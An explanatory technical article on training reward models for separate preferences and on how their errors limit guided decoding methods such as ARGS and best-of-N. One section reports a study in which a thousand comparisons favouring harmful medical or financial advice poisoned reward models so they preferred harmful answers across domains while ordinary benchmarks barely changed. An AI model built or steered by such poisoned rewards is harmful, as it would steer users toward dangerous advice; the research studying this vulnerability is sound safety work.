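# Training reward models for separate preferences, and how their errors limit guided decoding

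## Reward models, preference categories and guided decoding

A reward model gives a piece of text a score meant to measure how well it satisfies a preference, such as helpfulness, harmlessness, humor, or a particular reader's taste. Developers usually make one by training a language model on comparisons, which are pairs of answers to the same prompt with a label showing which is better. Reward models are best known for their use in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which became famous with ChatGPT. In this technique, developers score a language model's answers with the reward model and adjust the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

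Guided decoding instead uses the reward model's score to influence which tokens, sentences or whole drafts are kept as the language model generates text. The language model, called the base model, stays frozen. Other names for guided decoding include test-time alignment, controlled decoding and reward-guided decoding.

The main reason to use guided decoding is that it avoids the cost of training a large language model. In *PARM*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out that many researchers cannot afford to train a 65-billion-parameter model; in their experiments, a 7-billion-parameter reward model guided a frozen model of that size. In *GenARM*, Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2025) steered a 70-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter one. Guided decoding is also more flexible. A developer who retrains the language model by reinforcement learning has to do it again for every new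 balance between, say, helpfulness and harmlessness, whereas guided decoding can change the balance from one request to the next. However, the reward model has to run whenever someone asks for text, and *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (2025) identifies this interaction with an external reward model as the major cause of the approach's inefficiency.

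### Tokens, comparisons and the Bradley-Terry loss

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. The program draws one token from that distribution, appends it, and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024, *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*). For example, if an answer's three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the answer has probability 0.18.

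The training data for a reward model consists of triples: a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. The labels come from human annotators or from another language model prompted to judge. Nobody writes down a score. The scores have to come out of the comparisons, and the usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out as follows. Each answer has a hidden positive strength, and a judge picks answer 1 over answer 2 with probability strength 1 / (strength 1 + strength 2). If each strength is the exponential of a reward r, this becomes

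P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r1 − r2))),

the logistic function of the difference between the two rewards. A gap of 0 means a coin toss. A gap of 1.2 means a 77% chance that the higher-scoring answer wins, and a gap of 3 means 95%.

The loss on each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the label it was shown. If the model scores the preferred answer 1.2 above the rejected one, that probability is about 0.77 and the loss is −log 0.77, or about 0.26. If the model scores the preferred answer 1.2 below the rejected one, the loss is about 1.46, and the training step pushes on the gap more than three times as hard. Training tries to minimize the average loss over the dataset.

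The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so rewards of 3.2 and 2.0 are equivalent to −5.0 and −6.2, and a single reward means nothing by itself. Both answers in a comparison share a prompt, so adding the same prompt-dependent constant to both rewards doesn't change the loss. An answer that scores 4 on one question is therefore not necessarily better than an answer that scores 2 on another.

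A reward model is usually a language model with a small added layer, which converts the model's internal state at the last token into one number, the score. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes that the usual method discards the layer's outputs at all earlier tokens, in both training and use. This is harmless for judging finished answers, but it makes the scores of unfinished text unreliable.

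### What guided decoding aims at

Two wishes pull against each other here. The output should score highly, and it should stay close to what the base model would have written, because the base model is what keeps the text fluent and sensible. The standard way to combine them is to look for the distribution over answers that maximises

average reward − beta × (divergence from the base model),

where the divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and beta is a positive number that sets the price of moving. This is the same objective that reinforcement learning from human feedback pursues by training. It has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in a few lines: divide through by beta, and the expression turns into minus the divergence between the distribution sought and one particular distribution, plus a term that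 no choice can affect. A divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two distributions coincide. So the answer is that particular distribution:

aligned probability of an answer ∝ base probability × exp(reward / beta).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to": one multiplies every answer's base probability by its factor and then rescales so that the total is 1.

A larger beta weakens the reward's effect on the base model. If one answer's reward is 1 higher than another's, its odds against that answer are multiplied by exp(1/beta), which is about 2.7 at beta 1, about 7.4 at beta 0.5 and about 22,000 at beta 0.1. A very large beta leaves the base model almost unchanged, and as beta approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring answer approaches 1. At beta 1, if the base model finds two answers equally likely and their rewards differ by 1.2, the steered model chooses the better of the two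 77% of the time, the same rate at which the Bradley-Terry model predicts judges would pick it.

The formula multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by a factor that depends on the answer's reward. An answer that the base model would almost never produce stays rare unless its reward is enormous, so guided decoding chooses among answers the base model already produces.

Notation for steering strength differs between papers. *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025) writes the same target with exp(beta × reward), so a large beta there means strong steering, the opposite of the convention used here. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) also multiplies the reward, but uses lambda for the multiplier.

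### Each token, each block, or the whole answer

Rescaling the total to 1 would require the reward of every possible answer, and there are far too many to list. Practical methods therefore approximate the target, and they differ mainly in how much text the base model generates before they apply the reward.

Steering at each token changes the next-token probabilities directly. Each candidate token's base probability is multiplied by an exponential of its reward, and the next token is drawn from the rescaled probabilities. This gives the finest control, but it requires a reward for every candidate at every step. That reward must also account for the text that follows, since a token's merit depends mostly on where it leads. Mudgal and colleagues trained a "prefix scorer" to estimate the reward the finished answer would receive on average if the base model continued from the current point. Xu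 and colleagues built the reward model itself as a language model, called an autoregressive reward model, which scores all possible next tokens in a single pass.

In block-by-block steering, the base model generates several short continuations, the scorer rates them, and the program keeps the best one and continues from it. A block can be a fixed number of tokens, a sentence, or a step in a chain of reasoning. Mudgal and colleagues give an example with four continuations of four tokens each. The program uses the reward only to choose among continuations, so the base model's probabilities don't change.

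In best-of-N, the base model writes N complete answers to the prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees the answer with the highest score. It is the simplest of these procedures and the only one that uses an ordinary reward model strictly for the job it was trained on, scoring complete answers. It also works when one can obtain the base model's text but not its probabilities. According to Lambert, related techniques are common in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which spend extra computation on a query. Best-of-N uses the number of answers, rather than beta, to set the strength of selection, and a larger N makes selection stronger.

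Best-of-N with N at 16, as in one of Xu and colleagues' comparisons, requires sixteen times as much work from the base model, and the user sees nothing until the last draft is done. Choosing among candidates block by block eases both problems. The user waits only for a block, and Mudgal and colleagues reached the same reward as best-of-N with up to ten times fewer candidates. That saving makes sense because choices compound. Picking one of four continuations at ten successive points selects one of about a million possible paths but requires generating only forty blocks. Best-of-N is crude, but Mudgal and colleagues observe that it often gets more reward for a given divergence from the base model than methods designed to optimise that trade-off.

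### Preference categories and their weights

The discussion so far has assumed a single reward, but people want several things from an answer, and these can conflict. Xu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to post a tweet that looks as if it came from the president. A model trained only on helpfulness comparisons explained how to do it, including using the president's real profile photo, while one trained only on harmlessness comparisons refused. When the researchers guided a base model with both rewards at equal strength, it advised against impersonation and suggested a parody account.

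A preference category is a criterion for comparing answers, such as helpfulness, harmlessness, humour or a single user's taste. Each pair of answers in the data has a separate label for each category, so answer 1 can be preferred for helpfulness and answer 2 for harmlessness.

Lin and colleagues define a preference vector as a list of non-negative weights, one per category, that sum to one. For example, (0.3, 0.7) puts 30% of the weight on the first category and 70% on the second. The combined reward is the weighted sum of the separate rewards, and it replaces the single reward in the formula above. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) describes a very similar setup, with a frozen base model, one reward per objective, and user-specified weights.

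Systems differ in how many reward models stand behind that sum.

The simplest setup uses one reward model for one preference, but that preference may already be a mixture of several. In the widely used HH-RLHF dataset, each pair of responses has a single label for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The annotators have already set the balance between the two, and changing it requires new labels.

One approach trains a separate reward model for each preference category, on that category's own labels, and adds their rewards together. It uses the preference vector only at decoding time. Xu and colleagues' GenARM works this way. Adding a category requires training only one new model, but all the models have to run during generation.

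The remaining option is a single model that takes the preference weights as input. PARM, by Lin and colleagues, is a reward model trained on all categories at once, with parameters that change with the preference vector. Only one reward model runs, however many categories there are. Lin and colleagues argue that it should also steer more faithfully, since separately trained models may conflict when their scores are added. The drawback is that adding a category means retraining the shared model.

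### A worked example, and the gap between proxy and true reward

Suppose the base model's next token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. The helpfulness reward is 1 for A and 0 for B, and the harmlessness reward is 0 for A and 1 for B. The user gives helpfulness a weight of 0.3 and harmlessness a weight of 0.7, and beta is 1.

The combined reward of A is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, and that of B is 0.7. Multiplying each original probability by the exponential of the combined reward gives 0.6 × exp(0.3) ≈ 0.81 for A and 0.4 × exp(0.7) ≈ 0.81 for B. After rescaling, A has a probability of about 50%, down from 60%. Swapping the weights, for a user who puts helpfulness first, raises A to about 69% without changing any model.

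The weights reflect the relative importance of each preference only if the rewards share a scale. If the harmlessness model produced numbers twice as large, so that B scored 2, A would fall to about 33%, even though the ranking of the tokens and the user's wishes had not changed. Reward models trained on different data or with different settings do produce scores with different spreads. Xu and colleagues used harmlessness coefficients up to 5 but helpfulness coefficients only up to 1, which suggests that their two rewards were on different scales. *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) normalises the scores within each batch of candidates before applying the weights, so rescaling a reward model does not change the result.

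If the harmlessness model mistakenly gives B a score of 0.5 instead of 1, B's combined reward drops to 0.35. A's probability is then about 59%, barely different from its probability under the base model without steering.

The proxy reward is the number the system optimises, and the true reward is the quality that number stands for. In the example, the true combined reward averages 0.46 without steering. Steering by the correct scores raises it to about 0.50, while steering by the faulty scores raises it to only about 0.465, an eighth of the possible gain. Outside a made-up example, the true reward cannot be observed, which is why a proxy is used. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) describes a trained reward model as a proxy for human judgement. The proxy can differ from the true reward because the model fits its comparisons badly. It can also differ when the model fits them well,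 if the comparisons, which labellers make in a controlled setting, do not match what users want. Lambert regards a reward model as at best correlated with how useful the final system is.

How much a given mistake matters depends on beta:

| Beta | Probability of A, correct rewards | Probability of A, faulty harmlessness reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59% | 60% |
| 1 | 50% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 58% |
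| 0.1 | 3% | 48% |

The reward model's mistake has almost no visible effect at beta 10, where the reward has little influence, but it decides the outcome at beta 0.1. Stronger steering increases both the benefit of a good reward model and the harm from a bad one. Past some point, optimising a flawed proxy further can lower the true reward.

The faulty harmlessness model would also pass the usual test, which is accuracy. Accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons (pairs kept out of training) in which the model scores the preferred answer higher. B should score higher than A on harmlessness, and the model gives B 0.5 and A 0, so it gets this comparison right. Accuracy depends only on the order of the two scores, while the exponential formula also depends on the difference between them.

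Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the rewards, so an error of this kind can have no effect on it. If A and B are complete answers and we draw four drafts, the correct rewards select B whenever it appears, which is 87% of the time. The faulty rewards do the same, because B's 0.35 is still higher than A's 0.3. But the margin is small. If the harmlessness model had given B 0.4, B's combined reward would be 0.28, and best-of-four would return A 97% of the time, compared with 60% for the base model alone.

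## What a small set of comparisons can teach a reward model

It is realistic to collect a thousand to ten thousand comparisons for one preference category. That is too few to teach a model to read, or to tell good medical advice from bad. The usual method therefore starts from a pretrained model, so the comparisons only have to adapt what the model already represents to the preference.

### The recipe and its test set

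A developer starts from a pretrained language model, the backbone, and adds a small layer, the scalar head, that outputs the reward. The head is a single list of weights, 4,096 of them in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the common design, trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. Training the head alone can only reweight the features the backbone already computes, so developers normally train the backbone too.

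Adjusting every weight takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of that memory use, and the survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) calls it the standard approach for large models. LoRA freezes each large weight matrix and adds a correction, which is the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million weights, a rank-32 correction is a 4,096-by-32 matrix times a 32-by-4,096 matrix. Training adjusts only those 262,144 numbers, 1.6% of the original count, but the correction can change the matrix's output in only 32 independent directions.

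That restriction sometimes lowers quality. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reviews the evidence. On GPT-3, LoRA with ranks of 1 to 8 matched or beat full fine-tuning, but on T5-base, a smaller model, it averaged about two points lower across more than 100 tasks. On Llama-2-7B, LoRA fell short of full fine-tuning at ranks 16 and 64, and at rank 256 it caught up only for instruction tuning.

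LoRA does not prevent overfitting either. With 1,000 comparisons, a single adapted matrix has 262 trainable parameters per comparison, and the backbone has many such matrices. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), a reward model trained on scientists' ratings of research hypotheses reached nearly 90% accuracy on its training pairs but less than 60% on test pairs. The researchers traced this to redundant data. If a scientist ranks five hypotheses, the ranking yields ten pairs, but the four pairs of neighbours already imply the other six, so the number of pairs can overstate how much information a dataset contains. When trained on only the neighbouring pairs, the best model reached about 61.5% accuracy on the test set.

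A gap like that shows up only on a held-out split, and a small split measures accuracy imprecisely. If a model's accuracy is p on n independent pairs, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. A developer who holds out a tenth of 1,000 comparisons has 100 test pairs. A measured accuracy of 70% then has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 61% to 79%. With 1,000 held-out pairs, the standard error is 1.4 points and the range is 67% to 73%.

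Choosing between two models is no easier. Suppose they disagree on 20 of 100 test pairs, and one is right on 12 of those and the other on 8. The measured difference is 4 points, with a standard error of about 4.5. If ten settings are tried and the best score on the same 100 pairs is reported, that score tends to be too high, because the best setting wins partly by luck. According to *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, early reports that LoRA equalled full fine-tuning had this flaw because they used the same set to pick the checkpoint and report the result. One remedy is to train five times, holding out a different fifth of the comparisons each time, so that every comparison is tested once. This measures the training recipe rather than any one of the five models.

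### What a tenth of the labels buys

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, trained reward models on small and large shares of the same data. They set aside 10% of each preference dataset for evaluation and trained an oracle reward model, a stand-in for the true reward, on the remaining 90%. They trained a second reward model, the "picker", on a tenth of that 90% (9% of the whole dataset) and used it to choose between candidate answers. They trained both with the same settings: two passes over the data and full fine-tuning rather than LoRA. For two datasets, Nectar and Skywork, they instead used an existing public reward model as the oracle.

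The researchers then sampled two answers per prompt, let the picker choose one, and scored the choice with the oracle. The answers came from four language models, which they had also trained on the small share using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that fits a language model to comparisons without a separate reward model. The last column of the table compares the picker's choices with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token.

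| Dataset | Oracle accuracy | Picker accuracy | Change in oracle score, best-of-two against greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 76.2% | 69.5% | +0.07 to +0.18 |
| Argilla | 92.3% | 82.5% | +0.54 to +0.61 |
| OpenRLHF Mixture | 85.6% | 77.9% | +0.67 to +0.92 |
| HH-RLHF | 70.2% | 62.4% | +0.17 to +0.27 |
| Nectar | external | 93.0% | +0.52 to +0.98 |
| Skywork | external | 78.1% | −1.45 to +0.59 |

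Training on ten times the data raised accuracy by 6.7 to 9.8 points. The pickers' margin over chance (50%) was already 61% to 78% of the oracles' margin. The choice of dataset mattered more than the amount of data, since the pickers' accuracies ranged from 62.4% to 93.0% across datasets. Some preferences are easier to learn, or more consistently labelled, than others.

Selection raised the oracle's score over the greedy baseline in 22 of the 24 combinations of dataset and language model. Both losses came from Qwen models on Skywork. The sizes of these changes can't be compared across rows because each oracle has its own scale. Greedy and sampled answers also differ before selection, so a loss may come from two poor drafts rather than a poor choice between them. Using one of the two drafts, chosen at random, as the baseline would better isolate the picker's contribution.

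A weak picker can help only a little when choosing between two drafts. Compared with the average result of a random draw, a right choice gains half the difference in quality between the drafts, and a wrong choice loses half. If a picker is right with probability p regardless of the size of the difference, it captures 2p − 1 of the gain a perfect picker would get. A picker that is right 62.4% of the time therefore captures about 25% of that gain, and one that is right 82.5% of the time captures 65%.

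A human evaluation in the same paper gave a more worrying result. Forty raters made 502 judgements on answers from the 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on Skywork data. They preferred the paper's own decoding method to greedy DPO 58.7% of the time and to best-of-two 73.5% of the time. Best-of-two therefore did worse with people than greedy decoding, although the oracle had scored it 0.59 higher. If the judgements were split evenly among the four rival methods, the gap between those percentages is about two and a half standard errors. An oracle trained on more data is still a proxy for human judgement, and where the picker's comparisons are a subset of the oracle's, the two can share mistakes that the oracle will then miss.

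More data seems to bring diminishing returns. Berdoz and colleagues repeated the Skywork experiment with increasing shares of the training data. The oracle's score for best-of-two rose from −2.11 with 1% of the data to −0.89 with 25% and −0.35 with 50%, then fell to −0.56 with all of it. The language model's training data also increased, so the improvement isn't due to the picker alone.

A reward model can learn more from the same number of comparisons when the labels carry more information, such as attribute ratings or the strength of each preference. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) used simulated response times as a sign of strength, on the principle that people decide faster when their preference is stronger. On synthetic data, its method matched an ordinary Bradley-Terry model while using 61% to 83% as many comparisons. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou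 and colleagues, 2026) used real labels from HelpSteer2, in which people compare two answers on a seven-level scale from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). With 8,677 training examples, a model that learned from all seven levels made 282 errors on the public benchmark RewardBench, compared with 433 for a model that used only the direction of each preference.

However, the model's predictions of preference strength did not generalize well. It predicted the exact level for 60.2% of its training examples but 29.7% of the 448 test examples. These errors matter in guided decoding because the size of a reward difference determines how strongly the reward influences the output. A few thousand comparisons can teach a usable ranking for many categories, and more labels then improve accuracy slowly. The same comparisons teach the distances between scores much less reliably.

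### Wrong labels

It is hard to know how many labels are wrong in practice. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a program to flag implausible labels in five common datasets. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP. The HH-RLHF figure is probably too high an estimate of its wrong labels. If 39% were wrong at random, a perfect reward model would agree with only 61% of the held-out labels, but the oracle of Berdoz and colleagues agreed with 70.2%.

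Random labelling errors shrink the reward gap between answers before they change the ranking. Suppose 95% of careful judges prefer answer 1, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 3, and careless work flips a quarter of the labels. The share of labels in favour of answer 1 falls to 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.05, or 72.5%, which corresponds to a gap of 0.97. Answer 1 still gets the higher reward, but by only a third of the original margin. With unlimited data, this would be the only harm, and a developer could compensate with a smaller beta.

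In a small dataset, labelling errors don't average out, and the training loss gives mislabelled pairs more influence than correct ones. If a model correctly scores the better text 3 points above the worse one, the loss is 0.05 when the pair is labelled correctly and 3.05 when it is mislabelled, and the mislabelled pair's gradient is about twenty times as large. Pan and colleagues argue that standard training therefore leads models to memorise wrong labels, and propose leaving out examples whose labels conflict with those of similar texts.

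Afsharrad and colleagues measured the damage by adding two kinds of noise to HelpSteer2's labels. Random noise replaces a label with any of the seven levels, each equally likely. Shift noise moves a label one level up or down at random. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench and on a second benchmark, RM-Bench.

| Share of labels corrupted | Random noise, RewardBench | Random noise, RM-Bench | Shift noise, RewardBench |
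|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 | 0.843 |
| 25% | 0.804 | 0.655 | 0.828 |
| 50% | 0.757 | 0.629 | 0.829 |
| 75% | 0.722 | 0.597 | 0.808 |
| 100% | 0.532 | 0.452 | 0.846 |

The drop from 0.843 to 0.804 at 25% random labels may only reflect variation between training runs. Under shift noise, the score was 0.808 with 75% of the labels corrupted and 0.846 with all of them corrupted. More noise should not help, so scores can apparently differ by nearly four points from one run to the next, and the researchers used a single random seed. Accuracy on RM-Bench does not fall at 25% random labels, but at 50% it falls on both benchmarks.

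Replacing 25% of the labels with random ones reverses only about 11% of them, and replacing half reverses about 21%. Of the seven label levels, three favor each response and one is a tie, so a random label reverses a clear preference three times in seven.

Randomizing half the labels lowered accuracy on RewardBench's safety questions only from 0.897 to 0.878, but on its harder chat questions from 0.728 to 0.636. A harmlessness reward model may therefore be less affected by careless labelling than one for a subtler quality.

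Afsharrad and colleagues call the shift noise "systematic" and credit the model's learned thresholds with absorbing it. A simpler explanation is that the shifts never reverse a clear preference. A label of +2 becomes +1 or +3, and a label of +1 becomes a tie or +2. The shifts also go up as often as down, so they cancel out on average. The experiment did not include a consistent bias, such as the one in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where a labeller rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong. Ten thousand labels from that person would teach the bias more firmly than one thousand. For a small dataset, occasional carelessness is therefore a modest problem, and checking labellers for consistent bias is more useful than hunting for isolated mistakes.

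### Spillover beyond the category

Comparisons from one category give a reward model no direct information about the others, so its behaviour there depends partly on its backbone. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama tended to favour words about agency, while those built on Gemma tended to favour words about communion, the warmth and closeness between people. Preference data reduced the difference, but in one family of reward models a marked gap remained after more than 630,000 comparisons, so a few thousand will not remove such biases.

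Comparisons about one subject can also change how a reward model judges answers about others, as Puri and Prakash showed in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026). They took two finished reward models from the Skywork series, one built on Llama and one on Qwen, that had been trained on 26 million preference pairs. They fine-tuned each on 1,000 comparisons about either medicine or personal finance, in which the label always favoured the harmful answer. In one example, a parent asks about a two-year-old's first seizure. The "preferred" answer says that an emergency department visit is usually unnecessary, while the "rejected" one tells the parent to have the child seen that day.

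Training followed the usual recipe of LoRA at rank 32, a fully trained scalar head, and one pass over the data. The test set had 799 pairs from eight areas of advice. A different language model wrote these pairs, so the reward models couldn't succeed by recognising the style of the model that wrote the training pairs.

Before fine-tuning, neither reward model preferred the harmful answer in any test pair. Afterwards, the Llama-based model trained on medical pairs preferred it in 86.0% of pairs from the seven other areas, and the one trained on financial pairs did so in 97.3%. The medical version's weakest transfer was to relationship advice, at 55%, which on 100 pairs is indistinguishable from chance. The effect was also weaker on questions further from the training data. On 800 pairs of answers to broad questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the two Llama-based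 versions preferred the harmful answer in 17% and 37% of cases.

The change barely showed on RewardBench 2, an ordinary benchmark. The Llama-based model's overall score fell from 83.8 to 78.5 after medical training and to 79.0 after financial training, still above the unmodified Qwen-based model's 77.9. Its safety score fell more, from 96.3 to 85.3 and 89.8 respectively, but not enough to suggest a reversal.

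To separate the effect of harmful content from that of fine-tuning itself, Puri and Prakash trained a control on 1,000 medical comparisons in which both answers were sound and the label favoured the politer one. The Llama-based model preferred the harmful answer in 9.5% of the test pairs, or 19.4% when the researchers retrained all the weights instead of using LoRA. It still preferred the harmless answer in most pairs, but politeness training shifted its preferences somewhat towards harmful ones. The politer training answers were longer and less specific, and the harmful test answers tended to be the more reassuring ones, which may explain the shift.

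Politeness training, the control, also cut the average lead of sound answers over harmful ones from 37 points to 3. At beta 10, a gap of 37 multiplies the odds of the sound answer by about 40, and a gap of 3 multiplies them by 1.35. A thousand harmless comparisons about manners would thus have removed most of the model's steering against bad advice. Accuracy doesn't reveal this loss, because the model was still right in nine test pairs out of ten.

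The harmful runs also began with this flattening. After 10 of 63 training steps, or 160 comparisons, the medical version's gap had shrunk from 37 to 8, but it still scored the sound answer higher 92% of the time. The reversal came later, after fine-tuning had squeezed the model's internal states for sound and harmful answers so close together that a small further rotation was enough to swap their order.

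The researchers also trained the corresponding language models on the same comparisons, using either supervised fine-tuning on only the harmful answers or DPO on the full pairs. They counted a language model as preferring an answer if it gave that answer the higher probability, adjusted for length.

| Model | Prefers harm before | After medical pairs | After financial pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama reward model | 0% | 87.6% | 97.6% |
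| Llama language model, supervised | 24.8% | 54.2% | 56.1% |
| Llama language model, DPO | 24.8% | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| Qwen reward model | 0% | 91.5% | 95.7% |
| Qwen language model, supervised | 22.5% | 46.3% | 47.4% |
| Qwen language model, DPO | 22.5% | 30.0% | 30.9% |

Puri and Prakash conclude that reward models are more vulnerable than language models. The direction of the result is convincing, but the two measurements are of different kinds. A reward model's score is its output, while a language model's probability for a whole prewritten answer is weak evidence of what it would write. In 800 test generations, the Llama models trained by DPO produced no misaligned answers. The researchers also did not use the reversed reward models to steer or train anything, so the harm to generated text remains an inference. Almost every figure comes from a single run, and both reward models come from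 one laboratory.

In the noise experiment, replacing a quarter of the 8,677 labels at random did little measurable damage, whereas 1,000 labels that all leaned the same way overturned what a model had learned from 26 million. This sort of generalisation makes small datasets useful, since nobody can label every kind of question, but it also means that a category's name is a poor guide to what its reward model has learned. Someone who trains a politeness model on a thousand comparisons should also test it on harmlessness pairs, checking the size of the score differences as well as their order, before adding its rewards to another model's.

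## Scoring unfinished text: ARGS and GenARM

Ordinary reward models are trained on complete answers, but token-by-token guided decoding requires scores for unfinished ones. This mismatch causes problems even with only one preference.

### The ARGS algorithm

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, took the simplest way round the problem and scored the unfinished text as if it were an answer. ARGS stands for Alignment as Reward-Guided Search. It writes each token in four steps:

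1. The base model computes the probability of every possible next token, and the program keeps the k most probable ones, typically ten.
2. The program appends each candidate in turn to the text so far, and the reward model scores the k resulting texts.
3. Each candidate's total is the logarithm of its base probability plus lambda times its reward.
4. The program keeps the candidate with the highest total and returns to step 1.

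Lambda sets the strength of steering and corresponds to 1/beta in the formula for the aligned distribution. Suppose three candidates have base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the texts ending in them have rewards of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.8. At lambda 1.5, the totals are 0.81, 0.60 and 1.09, so the program picks the least probable token. At lambda 0.5, they are −0.19, −0.60 and −0.71, so it picks the most probable one. A variant of the method draws the token at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with the totals.

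Each token requires one run of the base model and k runs of the reward model, one for each candidate. Both models can reuse their earlier computations, so the slowdown is smaller than the number of runs suggests. With ten candidates and a much smaller reward model, generation from a 2.7-billion-parameter base model took 1.9 times as long as without steering.

In the main experiment, Khanov and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the preferred answers in HH-RLHF and built a reward model from the result, with an accuracy of 74.6%. Steering raised the average reward from 5.73 to 6.87. They call this an improvement of nearly 20%, but a reward has no natural zero, so the percentage means little. They also used the same reward model both to steer the text and to grade it. A more independent evaluation used GPT-4 on 300 prompts. GPT-4 rated ARGS as better or tied in 64% of comparisons with greedy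 decoding, but in only 54% of comparisons with ordinary sampling from the most probable tokens. Since ties count in favour of ARGS, the lower figure is compatible with no advantage over sampling.

Two details suggest that the prefix scores were misleading. When Khanov and colleagues raised lambda past a certain point, the average reward of the finished answers fell, even though the reward model hadn't changed. They suspect that a large lambda favours short-term reward. In one of their sample answers, about winter gloves, the steered model recommended leather ones and then wrote seven consecutive sentences beginning "They are also", calling the gloves durable three times. This was still somewhat better than the unsteered model's answer, which only asked what a winter glove was.

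### Why prefix scores can be arbitrary

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) formalise the objection to ARGS in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*. Their Theorem 1 states that a reward model that minimises the Bradley-Terry loss on complete answers may give an unfinished answer any real number as its score.

In the proof, an answer's reward is the sum of contributions from its tokens, and a prefix's score is the sum up to that point. The loss depends only on the totals for complete answers. If a three-token answer has a total of 3, the contributions could be 1, 1 and 1, or 0, 0 and 3, or 5, −4 and 2, and the loss would be the same. Rashid and colleagues use the case in which every contribution except the last is zero. A program guided by such a reward model would write the same text as the base model until the final token.

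Other splits do active harm. Suppose someone asks whether to clean the bath with bleach and vinegar together, and the base model finds four answers equally likely:

| Opening | Score of the opening alone | Complete answers and their scores |
|---|---|---|
| "No" | 0 | "No, that releases chlorine gas": 3; "No, don't": 2 |
| "Yes" | 1.5 | "Yes, but open a window": 1; "Yes, go ahead": 0 |

The reward model ranks all six pairs of complete answers correctly. But at lambda 1, ARGS picks "Yes", because its total of 1.5 is higher than the 0 for "No", and ends with advice to open a window. If ARGS samples instead of taking the highest total, it begins with "No" 18% of the time. The aligned distribution, which weights each complete answer by the exponential of its reward, begins with "No" 88% of the time. Best-of-four scores only complete answers, and with the same reward model it returns a "No" answer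 94% of the time.

The theorem shows only what can happen. In practice, the same network scores both long and short texts, so what it has learned about complete answers could carry over to incomplete ones. Experiments are needed to measure how much carries over.

### How bad the scores are in practice

The largest set of measurements suggests that ordinary reward models fail almost completely at judging unfinished answers. For *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Alex Nikulkov of Meta trained seven such models of different sizes on the Skywork comparisons. Their accuracy ranged from 84% to 94% on complete answers, but only from 48% to 60% when they were given just the first half of each answer.

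The score from the reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B also typically changed by about 3 points from one token to the next. If noise makes two candidates for the same position differ by that much, then at lambda 1.5 it multiplies one candidate's odds by about 90, which is enough to override the base model's choice for most words.

Rashid and colleagues asked two volunteers to compare pairs of summaries, and measured how often a reward model trained on complete summaries agreed with them. Agreement was 80% for complete summaries but 50%, 43% and 50% for those cut off at a quarter, half and three quarters of their length. There were only ten pairs at each length, so these figures only suggest a trend.

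Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, studied how the problem changes with length. They call a reward model score-consistent if, whenever it scores one complete answer at least as high as another, it also does so for their first t tokens, for every t. They prove that token-by-token search with such a model finds the answer that the model scores highest. However, full consistency is too strict a requirement. Suppose "No" led to answers worth 3 and 0, and "Yes" to answers worth 2 and 1. Because 3 is higher than 2 but 0 is lower than 1, the two openings would need equal scores, and the search would have no basis for choosing between them.

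Their measurement is simpler than the definition. They cut both answers in labelled HH-RLHF comparisons after t tokens and count how often the reward model scores the beginning of the preferred answer higher. Ordinary reward models did so 57% of the time at 5 tokens and 60% at 50.

Xie and colleagues compare these rates with an ideal of 100%, which makes the rates look worse than they are. Even with complete answers, the reward model in ARGS and the oracle of Berdoz and colleagues agreed with only 70% to 75% of the HH-RLHF labels. A rate of 60% after 50 tokens is therefore perhaps 10 to 15 points below what the same kind of model could achieve with the whole text.

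*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) also provides some evidence for ordinary prefix scores, reporting a positive correlation between the rewards of partial and complete answers. Part of this correlation may come from differences between prompts. Some questions receive low scores whatever the answer, which would produce a correlation across prompts even if the scores did not distinguish between two possible openings of an answer.

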